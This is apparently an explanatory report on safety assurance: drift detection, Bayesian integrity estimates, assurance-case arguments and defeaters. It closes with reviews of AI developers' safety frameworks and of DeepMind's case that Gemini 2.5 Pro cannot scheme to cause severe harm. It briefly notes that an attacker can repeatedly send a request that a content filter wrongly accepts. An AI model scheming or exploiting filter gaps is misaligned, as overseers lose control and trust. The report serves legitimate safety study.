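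### Practical drift and warning thresholds

The relaxed barriers on the taxiing aircraft are an example of practical drift, the gradual departure of everyday operation from what the designers intended. The term comes from Scott Snook, and ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, adopts it in its *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2018). The manual lists causes of drift such as equipment that doesn't work as its designers predicted and procedures that staff cannot follow under some conditions. People find workarounds that get the job done, and some of these bypass safety controls.

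People can relax safety controls without intending any harm. Denney and Pai compare this to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when that is above the limit. Each relaxation makes the operation more efficient, and nothing bad happens. Even at the raised overrun probability of 2.4 in 10,000, there is a 79 percent chance of 1,000 operations without an overrun, so a clean record is weak evidence that the risk has not grown.

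Safety indicators set a limit on a measured quantity over a stated number of operations or hours, and are meant to expose drift before an accident happens. For perception failover, Denney and Pai propose a limit of two failures in 10 taxi operations. They add one standard deviation to the original 75 percent, which gives about 82.5 percent, or roughly eight successes in 10.

That threshold works poorly with either denominator. If all 10 operations are demands, a barrier that still has its original 75 percent integrity will exceed the limit 47 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of operations are demands, a barrier that never works will exceed it about 1 percent of the time. A team should calculate both probabilities before adopting an indicator, because a threshold that looks strict may rarely detect a failed barrier.

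Another common approach bases the limits on recent history. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* takes yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5, which have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It sets the next year's alert levels at one, two and three standard deviations above the average, or 3.5, 4 and 4.5. These levels should detect a sudden jump, but a slow rise is harder to detect because each bad year raises the average for later ones. If the rates kept alternating but also rose by 0.1 a year, they would never reach the second alert level, although the underlying rate would be a third higher after ten years. The risk ratio avoids this problem because its denominator is always the approved baseline.

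Denney and Pai can also fit a trend line to successive risk ratios. A steady upward slope would be a sign of practical drift even if no single value was alarming.

In slides from 2023, Denney and colleagues give a simpler rule that needs no probability distributions. Suppose a check missed 10 of its first 1,000 demands, a miss probability of 1 percent. The expected number of misses in the next 200 demands is 2, and this becomes the threshold. With two misses or fewer, the team leaves the estimate alone. With five, it recalculates:

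revised miss probability = (10 + 5) ÷ (1,000 + 200) = 1.25 percent

The threshold for the following 400 demands would then be five misses.

The result equals the mean of the corresponding beta distribution, but the rule applies the update only after a bad period. If a team follows it literally, good periods are never counted, and chance alone will push the estimate up. A check with a true miss probability of 1 percent would exceed the threshold of two misses in about a third of 200-demand periods. This upward drift makes the risk estimate cautious, but each revision also loosens the next threshold, so the team should keep comparing the estimate with the original.

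### When old evidence outweighs new

When an estimate rests on a large body of earlier evidence, a few unlucky results change it little, but a real decline also takes longer to show. Suppose a control's integrity drops suddenly from 99 to 95 percent, and the team sees every miss. The table shows how long the mean estimate takes to fall below 98 percent.

| Distribution before the decline | Demands needed | Misses by then |
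|---|---|---|
| Beta(99, 1) | about 33 | about 2 |
| Beta(990, 10) | about 330 | about 17 |
| Beta(9900, 100) | about 3,300 | about 170 |

The long delay in the last row could follow years of good service, when people are least likely to expect trouble. The flight tests have a similar effect in the taxiing example. They supply 32 of the 36 trials in the corrected estimate of 66.7 percent, but they reflect the barrier as it was before the operators relaxed it. The barrier has failed on all four demands since that change.

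An overconfident design estimate can outweigh a long operating record. In SINTEF's method, an engineer supplies an expected failure rate and a higher, cautious one, and the original estimate gets more weight the closer together the two are. If the expected rate is one failure per 100 million hours and the cautious rate is twice that, a site would need about 10,000 years of combined service before its own experience counted as much as the estimate. SINTEF therefore sets a minimum cautious rate of one failure per two million hours. By its formula, the same estimate then counts for as much as less than five years of service.

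SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* has been revised twice, and the 2023 edition still includes methods for updating failure rates and adjusting test intervals.

Teams can keep a heavy prior from hiding a decline by also examining recent demands separately. In 100 demands, a control at 99 percent has less than a 2 percent chance of four or more misses, while one at 95 percent has a 74 percent chance. Investigating whenever 100 demands produce at least four misses would therefore usually detect a drop from 99 to 95 percent, however much old evidence there was. Teams can also discount old results. Halving both numbers in Beta(990, 10) gives Beta(495, 5), which has the same mean but responds to new results about twice as fast.

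Herd and Heinemann go further and abandon ordinary Bayesian updating. In their method, confidence in a safety claim rises slowly while an indicator stays within its limit and drops at once when it goes outside. After extensive testing, ordinary updating barely responds to a run of new failures. Their cone detector, for example, found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, a catch rate of 95.7 percent, and ten more misses in a row would lower that only to 95.3 percent.

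The drawback of the faster response is that the resulting number is no longer an estimate of the catch rate and should not be used as one in a risk calculation. The method also depends on the indicator's threshold. In the cone example, a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. A detector that missed 40 percent of the nearby cones in every frame would never register a violation, and confidence in it would keep rising.

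### Keeping a separate estimate for each situation

All of these updates count all demands together. If a control works much better in some conditions than in others, the total can stay steady while the control performs very poorly in one of them. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a separate estimate for each operating situation, such as a rainy night or a clear day.

They tried it on a neural network that detects people and vehicles in photographs taken from cars. The catch rate for people, using labelled images, was:

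| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The estimates start from a Beta(1, 1) prior, so five out of 22 becomes 25 percent. The foggy images are too small a part of the total to affect the overall rate much.

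The evidence that the detector performs poorly in fog is stronger than Herd and colleagues suggest. They treat the fog result mainly as a gap in the data, which would justify more testing or restricting the detector's use in such conditions. But the middle 90 percent of the distribution for fog runs from about 12 to 40 percent, so even its upper end is far below the overall rate. The main reason to doubt this evidence is that several of the 22 people may appear in the same photograph, in which case the detections are not independent.

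A vehicle's sensors may not establish which situation it is in. If they give an 80 percent probability of fog and 20 percent of clear weather, *CUBICS* counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of one in clear weather. This uses ambiguous evidence but blurs the difference between the two estimates. When the researchers deliberately moved results from clear days into the count for fog, the fog estimate became too optimistic. Small errors mattered most for fog because its count had so little data.

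The method also needs enough demands in each situation. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight situations, but ten make 1,024, and most of those would have few results or none. An unforeseen condition would have no estimate. Within each situation, *CUBICS* gives old results the same weight as new ones, so its estimate is still slow to reflect a decline. It also doesn't account for unseen misses. Labels on the photographs showed where every person was, and the test of continuous updating used simulated outcomes, but a car in service would need one of the independent sources of truth described above.

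Separate estimates are particularly useful when the conditions of use change. An unchanged control may perform worse overall in winter because more of its demands come in fog. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that stays in one city as the seasons change. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine evidence from before the change with weighted evidence from after it, so the operator needs less new evidence. In its example, weather and traffic statistics may indicate that the new season brings fewer hazardous conditions. If they indicated more hazardous conditions, the old record would be a much weaker basis for a claim.

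### What should happen when an estimate falls

A lower integrity estimate matters because of what it does to the residual risk, so the first step is to put the new figure through the bow-tie. The 2023 slides distinguish risks that still meet the target level of safety from those that do not:

| What has changed | Risk is higher but meets the target | Risk exceeds the target |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the causes nor the barriers have got worse | The design is incomplete | Stop operating |
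| Some barriers have got worse | Improve them, or reallocate the targets | Stop operating, then add protection or redesign |
| Causes have become more frequent | Improve the barriers, or accept the risk | Add protection or redesign |

In the top row, accidents become more frequent even though every individual estimate still holds. This probably means that the bow-tie is missing a cause or that its barriers fail together more often than assumed in the calculation.

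When the cause is known, the obvious response is to fix it. For the taxiing aircraft, the operators could restore the original limits, although this would slow traffic. In process plants, more frequent testing can compensate for equipment that fails more often, because hidden failures are found sooner. SINTEF says that a site must halve the test interval if the observed failure rate is more than twice the design rate and the whole 90 percent confidence interval is above the design rate.

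The rule for testing less often is the same in reverse, except that doubling the test interval is optional. In SINTEF's example, 35 valves had one failure in three years, a rate of 1.1 per million hours against a design rate of 2.9. The observed rate is less than half the design rate, but its confidence interval extends up to 5.2, which is above the design rate, so the site should keep the same test interval.

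Reallocating targets means tightening one barrier's target because another barrier has fallen short of its own. Suppose two independent barriers on a path were allowed to miss 1 percent and 10 percent of demands, or 1 in 1,000 together. If the first misses 2 percent, the path still meets its target as long as the second misses no more than 5 percent. The team needs evidence that the second barrier performs that well on the demands the first has missed.

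When the weakness is confined to one situation, the operator can restrict use. For instance, a car could hand control to its driver in fog at dawn and drive itself in clear weather. This depends on recognising fog reliably, so the fog detector becomes a control with its own integrity. Herd and Heinemann also suggest extra human oversight. To prevent a system from switching back and forth, they would act only if a drop in confidence lasts for a set period or number of observations. That delay is reasonable for a minor indicator, but a team should not wait for more observations if the next miss could kill someone.

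The decision also has to reach the assurance case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which each monitored claim has a minimum confidence score, such as 95 percent. If confidence in a claim falls below that minimum, the software reopens the claim and marks it for review. Engineers then decide whether it needs a new proof, simulation or manual check. The researchers have so far implemented only the design-time part of the framework, so reopening claims during operation is still a proposal.

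After a repair, the team has to decide which earlier results still count. SINTEF uses only data from the period since a redesign, so that an old component's good record does not improve the estimate for the new one. A software fix may not have worked, so the cautious approach is to keep counting the misses that led to the repair, exclude the old version's successes, and restore the original figure only when the repaired control's performance on new demands supports it.

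## How should an assurance case argue for the figure?

An assurance case should treat the 99 percent as a claim and set out beneath it the evidence, the conditions in which it applies and the reasons it might be false. One example is the rover's movement check, which rejects readings that look reasonable but are physically impossible. The Troupe team published only the 99 percent, so the other numbers used here are made up.

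### An argument for one control

The hazard is that the rover acts on a wrong position. One path to it begins when the sensor produces a plausible wrong reading, and the argument for that path has these parts:

| Part | What it states |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Plausible wrong readings reach the position filter no more than once per 1,000 hours, which the project accepts. |
| Claim about the cause | The sensor produces no more than 75 such readings per 1,000 hours. |
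| Evidence for it | A ceiling camera revealed 20 of them in 400 hours of driving. |
| Claim about the control | The movement check stops at least 99 percent of them. |
| Evidence for it | In a test planned to allow one miss, the check kept 472 of 473 injected readings out of the filter. |
| Operating context | Indoor mapping in rooms up to 10 metres long, at up to 1 metre per second, with software version 2.3. |
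| Assumptions | The injected readings resemble real ones, and the rover knows its own speed as accurately in use as in the test. |

The main claim follows from multiplying the figures in the two supporting claims: 75 × 0.01 = 0.75 readings per 1,000 hours, which is within the limit. The camera's count gives a rate of 50 per 1,000 hours, but a count of only 20 is compatible with a long-run rate of up to about 73, so the claimed rate is 75. The evidence supports each supporting claim with 95 percent confidence. The chance that at least one is false is therefore at most 10 percent, so confidence in the main claim is at least 90 percent.

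The argument depends most on the step from the test result to the claim about the control. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate claims about what the evidence is from claims about what it means. "The check stopped 472 of 473 injected readings" states what the evidence is, and anyone can verify it from the test log. "The check stops at least 99 percent of wrong readings in use" interprets that evidence, and follows only if the injected readings were like the real ones. Such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt, so Bloomfield and Rushby state them separately in the argument.

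They also ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A check with 99.9 percent integrity would have a 98 percent chance of making 20 catches in a row, and one with 98 percent integrity would have a 67 percent chance, so that result barely distinguishes a good check from a poor one. A run of 299 catches would be about 310 times as likely for the good check as for the poor one.

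Assumptions need monitoring as well as claims, and Denney and Pai link safety indicators to both. For example, if the rover exceeded 1 metre per second, the test would no longer cover its use. An indicator on the rover's speed would warn the team of this even if the check had not yet missed anything.

A complete case would have a similar branch for every other cause, and a claim that the list of causes is complete. That claim matters because an accurate integrity figure does not protect against a cause missing from the bow-tie, but it can be the hardest to support. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) says that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. It traces the failures that did occur to the requirements themselves and to the work behind them, such as hazard analysis. In the fatal Boeing 737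 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

### Why a bare 99 percent fails review

Sljivo and colleagues give the 99 percent figure without a test, a definition of failure or an operating context. A reviewer could not even reject the figure, because they do not say what observation would contradict it.

The first and easiest repair is to label the figure as a target, a judgement or a measurement, and name the person or test it came from. The second is to define what counts as a wrong reading and state the operating context, so that two people counting misses would get the same answer. The test is worth running only after both repairs are made.

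If the team can't yet run a full test, it can claim a lower integrity. Thirty catches without a miss would support an integrity of about 90 percent, and at that figure the calculation gives 7.5 wrong readings per 1,000 hours reaching the filter. That is over the limit, so the team would know it needs more evidence, a better sensor or another control. Using the untested 99 percent would have put the result within the limit and hidden the problem.

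### Recording the reasons it could be false

A defeater is anything that would weaken or invalidate a claim in the case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. It fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. The rover's 99 percent has several possible defeaters:

| Possible defeater | How the team could answer it | Doubt that remains |
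|---|---|---|
| Real wrong readings are harder to recognise than the injected ones. | Compare the injected readings with those the camera revealed. | There are only 20 real ones to compare. |
| The rover slips on a smooth floor and misjudges its speed. | Repeat the test on a smooth floor, or restrict where the rover drives. | Someone may spill water on a good floor. |
| The check flags a reading after the filter has already used it. | Count late flags as misses. | The computer may respond more slowly under a heavier load. |
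| The engineers tested a different version of the software. | Match the version numbers in the test log and on the rover. | The next update reopens the question. |

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. These include how someone found it, which conditions it applies to, the limits of the solution, the remaining risk and the events that should prompt another review. They recommend keeping rejected objections too, since a later reviewer may want to know why the team dismissed them. They have tried the method in two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

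Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, requires a team to refute every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. Many small doubts can add up to a serious one, so in their work on quantifying confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether a program that searches code for faults has left tens of minor warnings or hundreds.

### Can software have a failure probability?

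Some engineers object to putting any such number on software. Hardware fails partly at random, so two identical valves may wear out years apart, and a failure rate describes them well. Khlaaf argues that software failures are systematic, meaning they come from design flaws and go away only when someone changes the design. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and also unhelpful, because doing so does not uncover the flaws. On this view, machine learning makes the problem worse, since the models are larger and more complex.

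Aviation standards require rigorous software development instead of a failure probability. Their levels of rigour run from E, the least demanding, to A.

Pai replies that a model can be completely deterministic and still have a failure probability, because its inputs vary:

P(failure) = the sum of P(*x*) over every input *x* that the model gets wrong

Suppose the movement check is deterministic, always accepting a false jump shorter than half a metre and always rejecting a longer one. The check's integrity is then 99 percent in a building where 1 percent of the sensor's false jumps are that short, and 95 percent in a building where 5 percent are.

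This answers the objection that the number is meaningless, but not the objection that it does not help uncover flaws. In the example, one design choice causes every miss. An engineer would notice this by looking at the misses but could not learn it from the percentage. The case should therefore describe the misses and their causes as well as count them.

Pai's definition also relies on a distribution of inputs that nobody knows exactly. Pai accepts that the true failure probability is therefore unknowable and that engineers can only estimate it from representative data. This matters less when a team can draw random samples from real use, because the team then does not need a formula for the distribution. Pai gives a bound that holds for any distribution. With about 26,400 independent samples, the measured error rate has at least a 99.9 percent chance of being within 1.2 percentage points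 of the true one.

The reply is much weaker when the team cannot sample the inputs the system will meet in use. Suppose the check stops 99 percent of wrong readings of the kinds tested, but 5 percent of the wrong readings in use are of new kinds. If the check misses all of those, its integrity is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent. To guarantee even 98 percent without knowing how the check handles new kinds, the team would have to show that they make up no more than about 1 percent of wrong readings in use.

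The distribution of inputs can also change over time. Pai proposes describing the operating conditions carefully and considering how long the distribution is likely to stay stable, which in effect limits how long the claim is valid. This does not work against an attacker who chooses the inputs. Someone who finds one request that a content filter wrongly accepts can send it repeatedly, so the filter's integrity against that person may be far below the figure for ordinary users.

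### What a software SIL shows

The SIL of a piece of software describes how rigorously engineers developed it. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from the records of similar valves, but new software has no such records. The standard IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for developing and checking software at each SIL. A supplier can follow the methods for SIL 2 without anyone measuring whether the software misses fewer than one demand in 100.

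*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls this an indirect assessment, because the developer shows that it followed a standard and the standard supplies the probability. The paper notes that no such standard exists for the most advanced AI systems, so their developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

Rigorous development can support a number when a team combines it with operating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, consider a system that its engineers are 95 percent confident has no critical faults. If it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for about another 10,000 without a critical failure is about 96 percent, even under the least favourable assumptions about the other 5 percent. An assessor who began by treating every failure rate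 as equally likely would put that chance at only one in 11 after the same 1,000 hours.

Almost all of the 96 percent comes from the initial 95 percent, however, since software without critical faults never fails critically. The case has to justify that initial figure with more than a SIL certificate. Even perfect code would not make up for a wrong specification, such as a speed limit set too high in the movement check.

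### Confidence in the whole argument

A test result supports the 99 percent only if the argument around it is sound. Strigini (2023) shows how doubt about the argument enters the risk. Suppose an argument shows that an aircraft has at most a one in a million chance of an accident per flight, and a regulator is 90 percent sure that the argument is correct. The upper limit on the risk is then:

0.9 × (one in a million) + 0.1 × (the risk if the argument is wrong)

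Strigini points out that the last quantity is typically unknown. If it were one in 1,000, the limit would be about one in 10,000, which is 100 times the figure in the argument.

The same calculation applies to the rover. If the team is 90 percent sure of an argument for a 1 percent miss probability, and the check would miss 20 percent of the time if the argument were wrong, the overall miss probability is 2.9 percent. Separate evidence that the check never misses more than 10 percent of the time would reduce this to 1.9 percent. A modest second line of evidence can therefore help more than a longer version of the first test.

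Some researchers go further and assign a probability to every part of the argument. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, and 95 percent confidence in its conclusion required 99.3 percent confidence in each. With 70 parts at that same level of confidence, multiplying the probabilities would give 61 percent. The researchers found it hard to produce credible numbers, but the attempt helped them improve the case.

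They used two methods from earlier versions of Assurance 2.0, one that multiplies confidence and another that adds up doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use, because both give very low results for any large argument and largely ignore its structure. For example, a second, different kind of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence, but multiplication lowers it. Their new method takes account of why an argument has several parts, and puts numbers last, after a check of the logic and a search for defeaters.

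Critics doubt that the numbers mean much. In a 2016 report for NASA, Graydon and Holloway gave counterexamples to several proposals for quantifying confidence. Flage (2025) observes that the probabilities in such models do not capture uncertainty in the knowledge behind them. An estimate of 90 percent looks the same whether it is based on years of data or a guess.

Numerical and verbal estimates can both mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the words "fair chance" in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby, who cite both cases, conclude that numbers can suppress or sharpen judgement, depending on how people use them.

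Confidence assessment also faces practical obstacles. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) found that practitioners see it as subjective, variable and hard to interpret, and are put off by the extra work. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimated the effort that three numerical methods require. Certus had the most complex worst case but took the least effort on average, so a team should not choose between methods on their worst cases alone.

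NASA's researchers have long wanted to use numbers to support the argument, not replace it. In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed adding numerical confidence to a qualitative argument. They rated confidence in parts of a drone's autopilot on a five-step scale, from very low to very high, and combined the ratings with a Bayesian network. Denney and colleagues' 2023 slides on dynamic assurance include the motto "The goal is insight, not numbers" and show a simpler way to display confidence, with each claim coloured green, orange or red. A claim is green only if everything beneath it is green, so a reader can trace an orange or red claim down to the weak evidence.

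The motto is about risk models built from bow-ties, and it is good advice for them. Such a model can show that the movement check matters more than the threshold check even if both integrity figures are somewhat wrong. The motto is less helpful when a case claims that the risk meets a numerical target, because that claim is true only if the numbers are accurate enough. A sensible compromise is to require a number for each control's integrity, because the risk calculation needs one, and to judge the argument as a whole mainly by its unresolved defeaters.

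### What reviewers found in AI developers' cases and frameworks

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage severe risks, and a few have published safety cases. Reviews from 2025 and 2026 found that both kinds of document often lack the parts needed to support an integrity figure.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, a company should state the highest risk it will accept, then set two linked thresholds. The first is a level of danger, such as a certain score on a test of hazardous skills. If a model reaches it, the company's safeguards must meet the second, a level of effectiveness. The company should also explain why meeting the second threshold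 keeps the residual risk within its tolerance.

If a company expects 1,000 serious attempts a year to obtain a harmful answer and tolerates one success, its safeguards must stop at least 99.9 percent of the attempts. A filter that stops 99 percent would let through ten. Without knowing the company's tolerance, nobody outside it could judge whether 99 percent was good enough.

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. The companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could have avoided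 much of the shortfall.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether the companies' documents contained a commitment, not how good it was, and what the companies do may differ from what their documents commit to. A company with a vague framework could have strong safeguards, but an outsider would still have no way to check the residual risk.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one case in more depth. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm through misaligned behaviour. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They praised the unusually clear presentation of its argument and the inclusion of some possible defeaters.

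Their first difficulty was that the case did not define "severe harm", so they had to supply a definition, which included losses above a billion dollars or at least 100 deaths from one incident. The case also applied to "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. An integrity figure would have equivalent gaps if the case did not define what counts as a failure or state the operating context.

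The reviewers also found no published hazard analysis, no targets for reducing risk and no quantitative analysis of the failures that would remain. These may exist inside the company. Several defeaters were unresolved, and the reviewers added more. For example, they challenged the assumption that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers.

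Other critics say the problem begins before anyone writes the case. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby report that none of the corporate or national frameworks they examined mentioned independent runtime guards or several layers of defence. The frameworks relied mainly on people trying to provoke bad behaviour and on adjusting the model afterwards. Engineers could test the integrity of a separate guard, whereas a model that serves as its own guard may fail at both jobs for the same reason.

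Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare research on AI safety cases with long-standing practice in other industries. They find that the AI research concentrates on tests at the time of release and contains little on risk assessment during design or evidence from later use. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the case. They warn of "paper safety", in which a case merely confirms a decision already made.

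They also criticise the structure of one published template for a case about cyberattacks. The template places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system "poses no risk" of novel attacks, without an argument to connect the two. Even excellent test results could not support "no risk", because a finite number of tests can only put an upper limit on how often a system fails.
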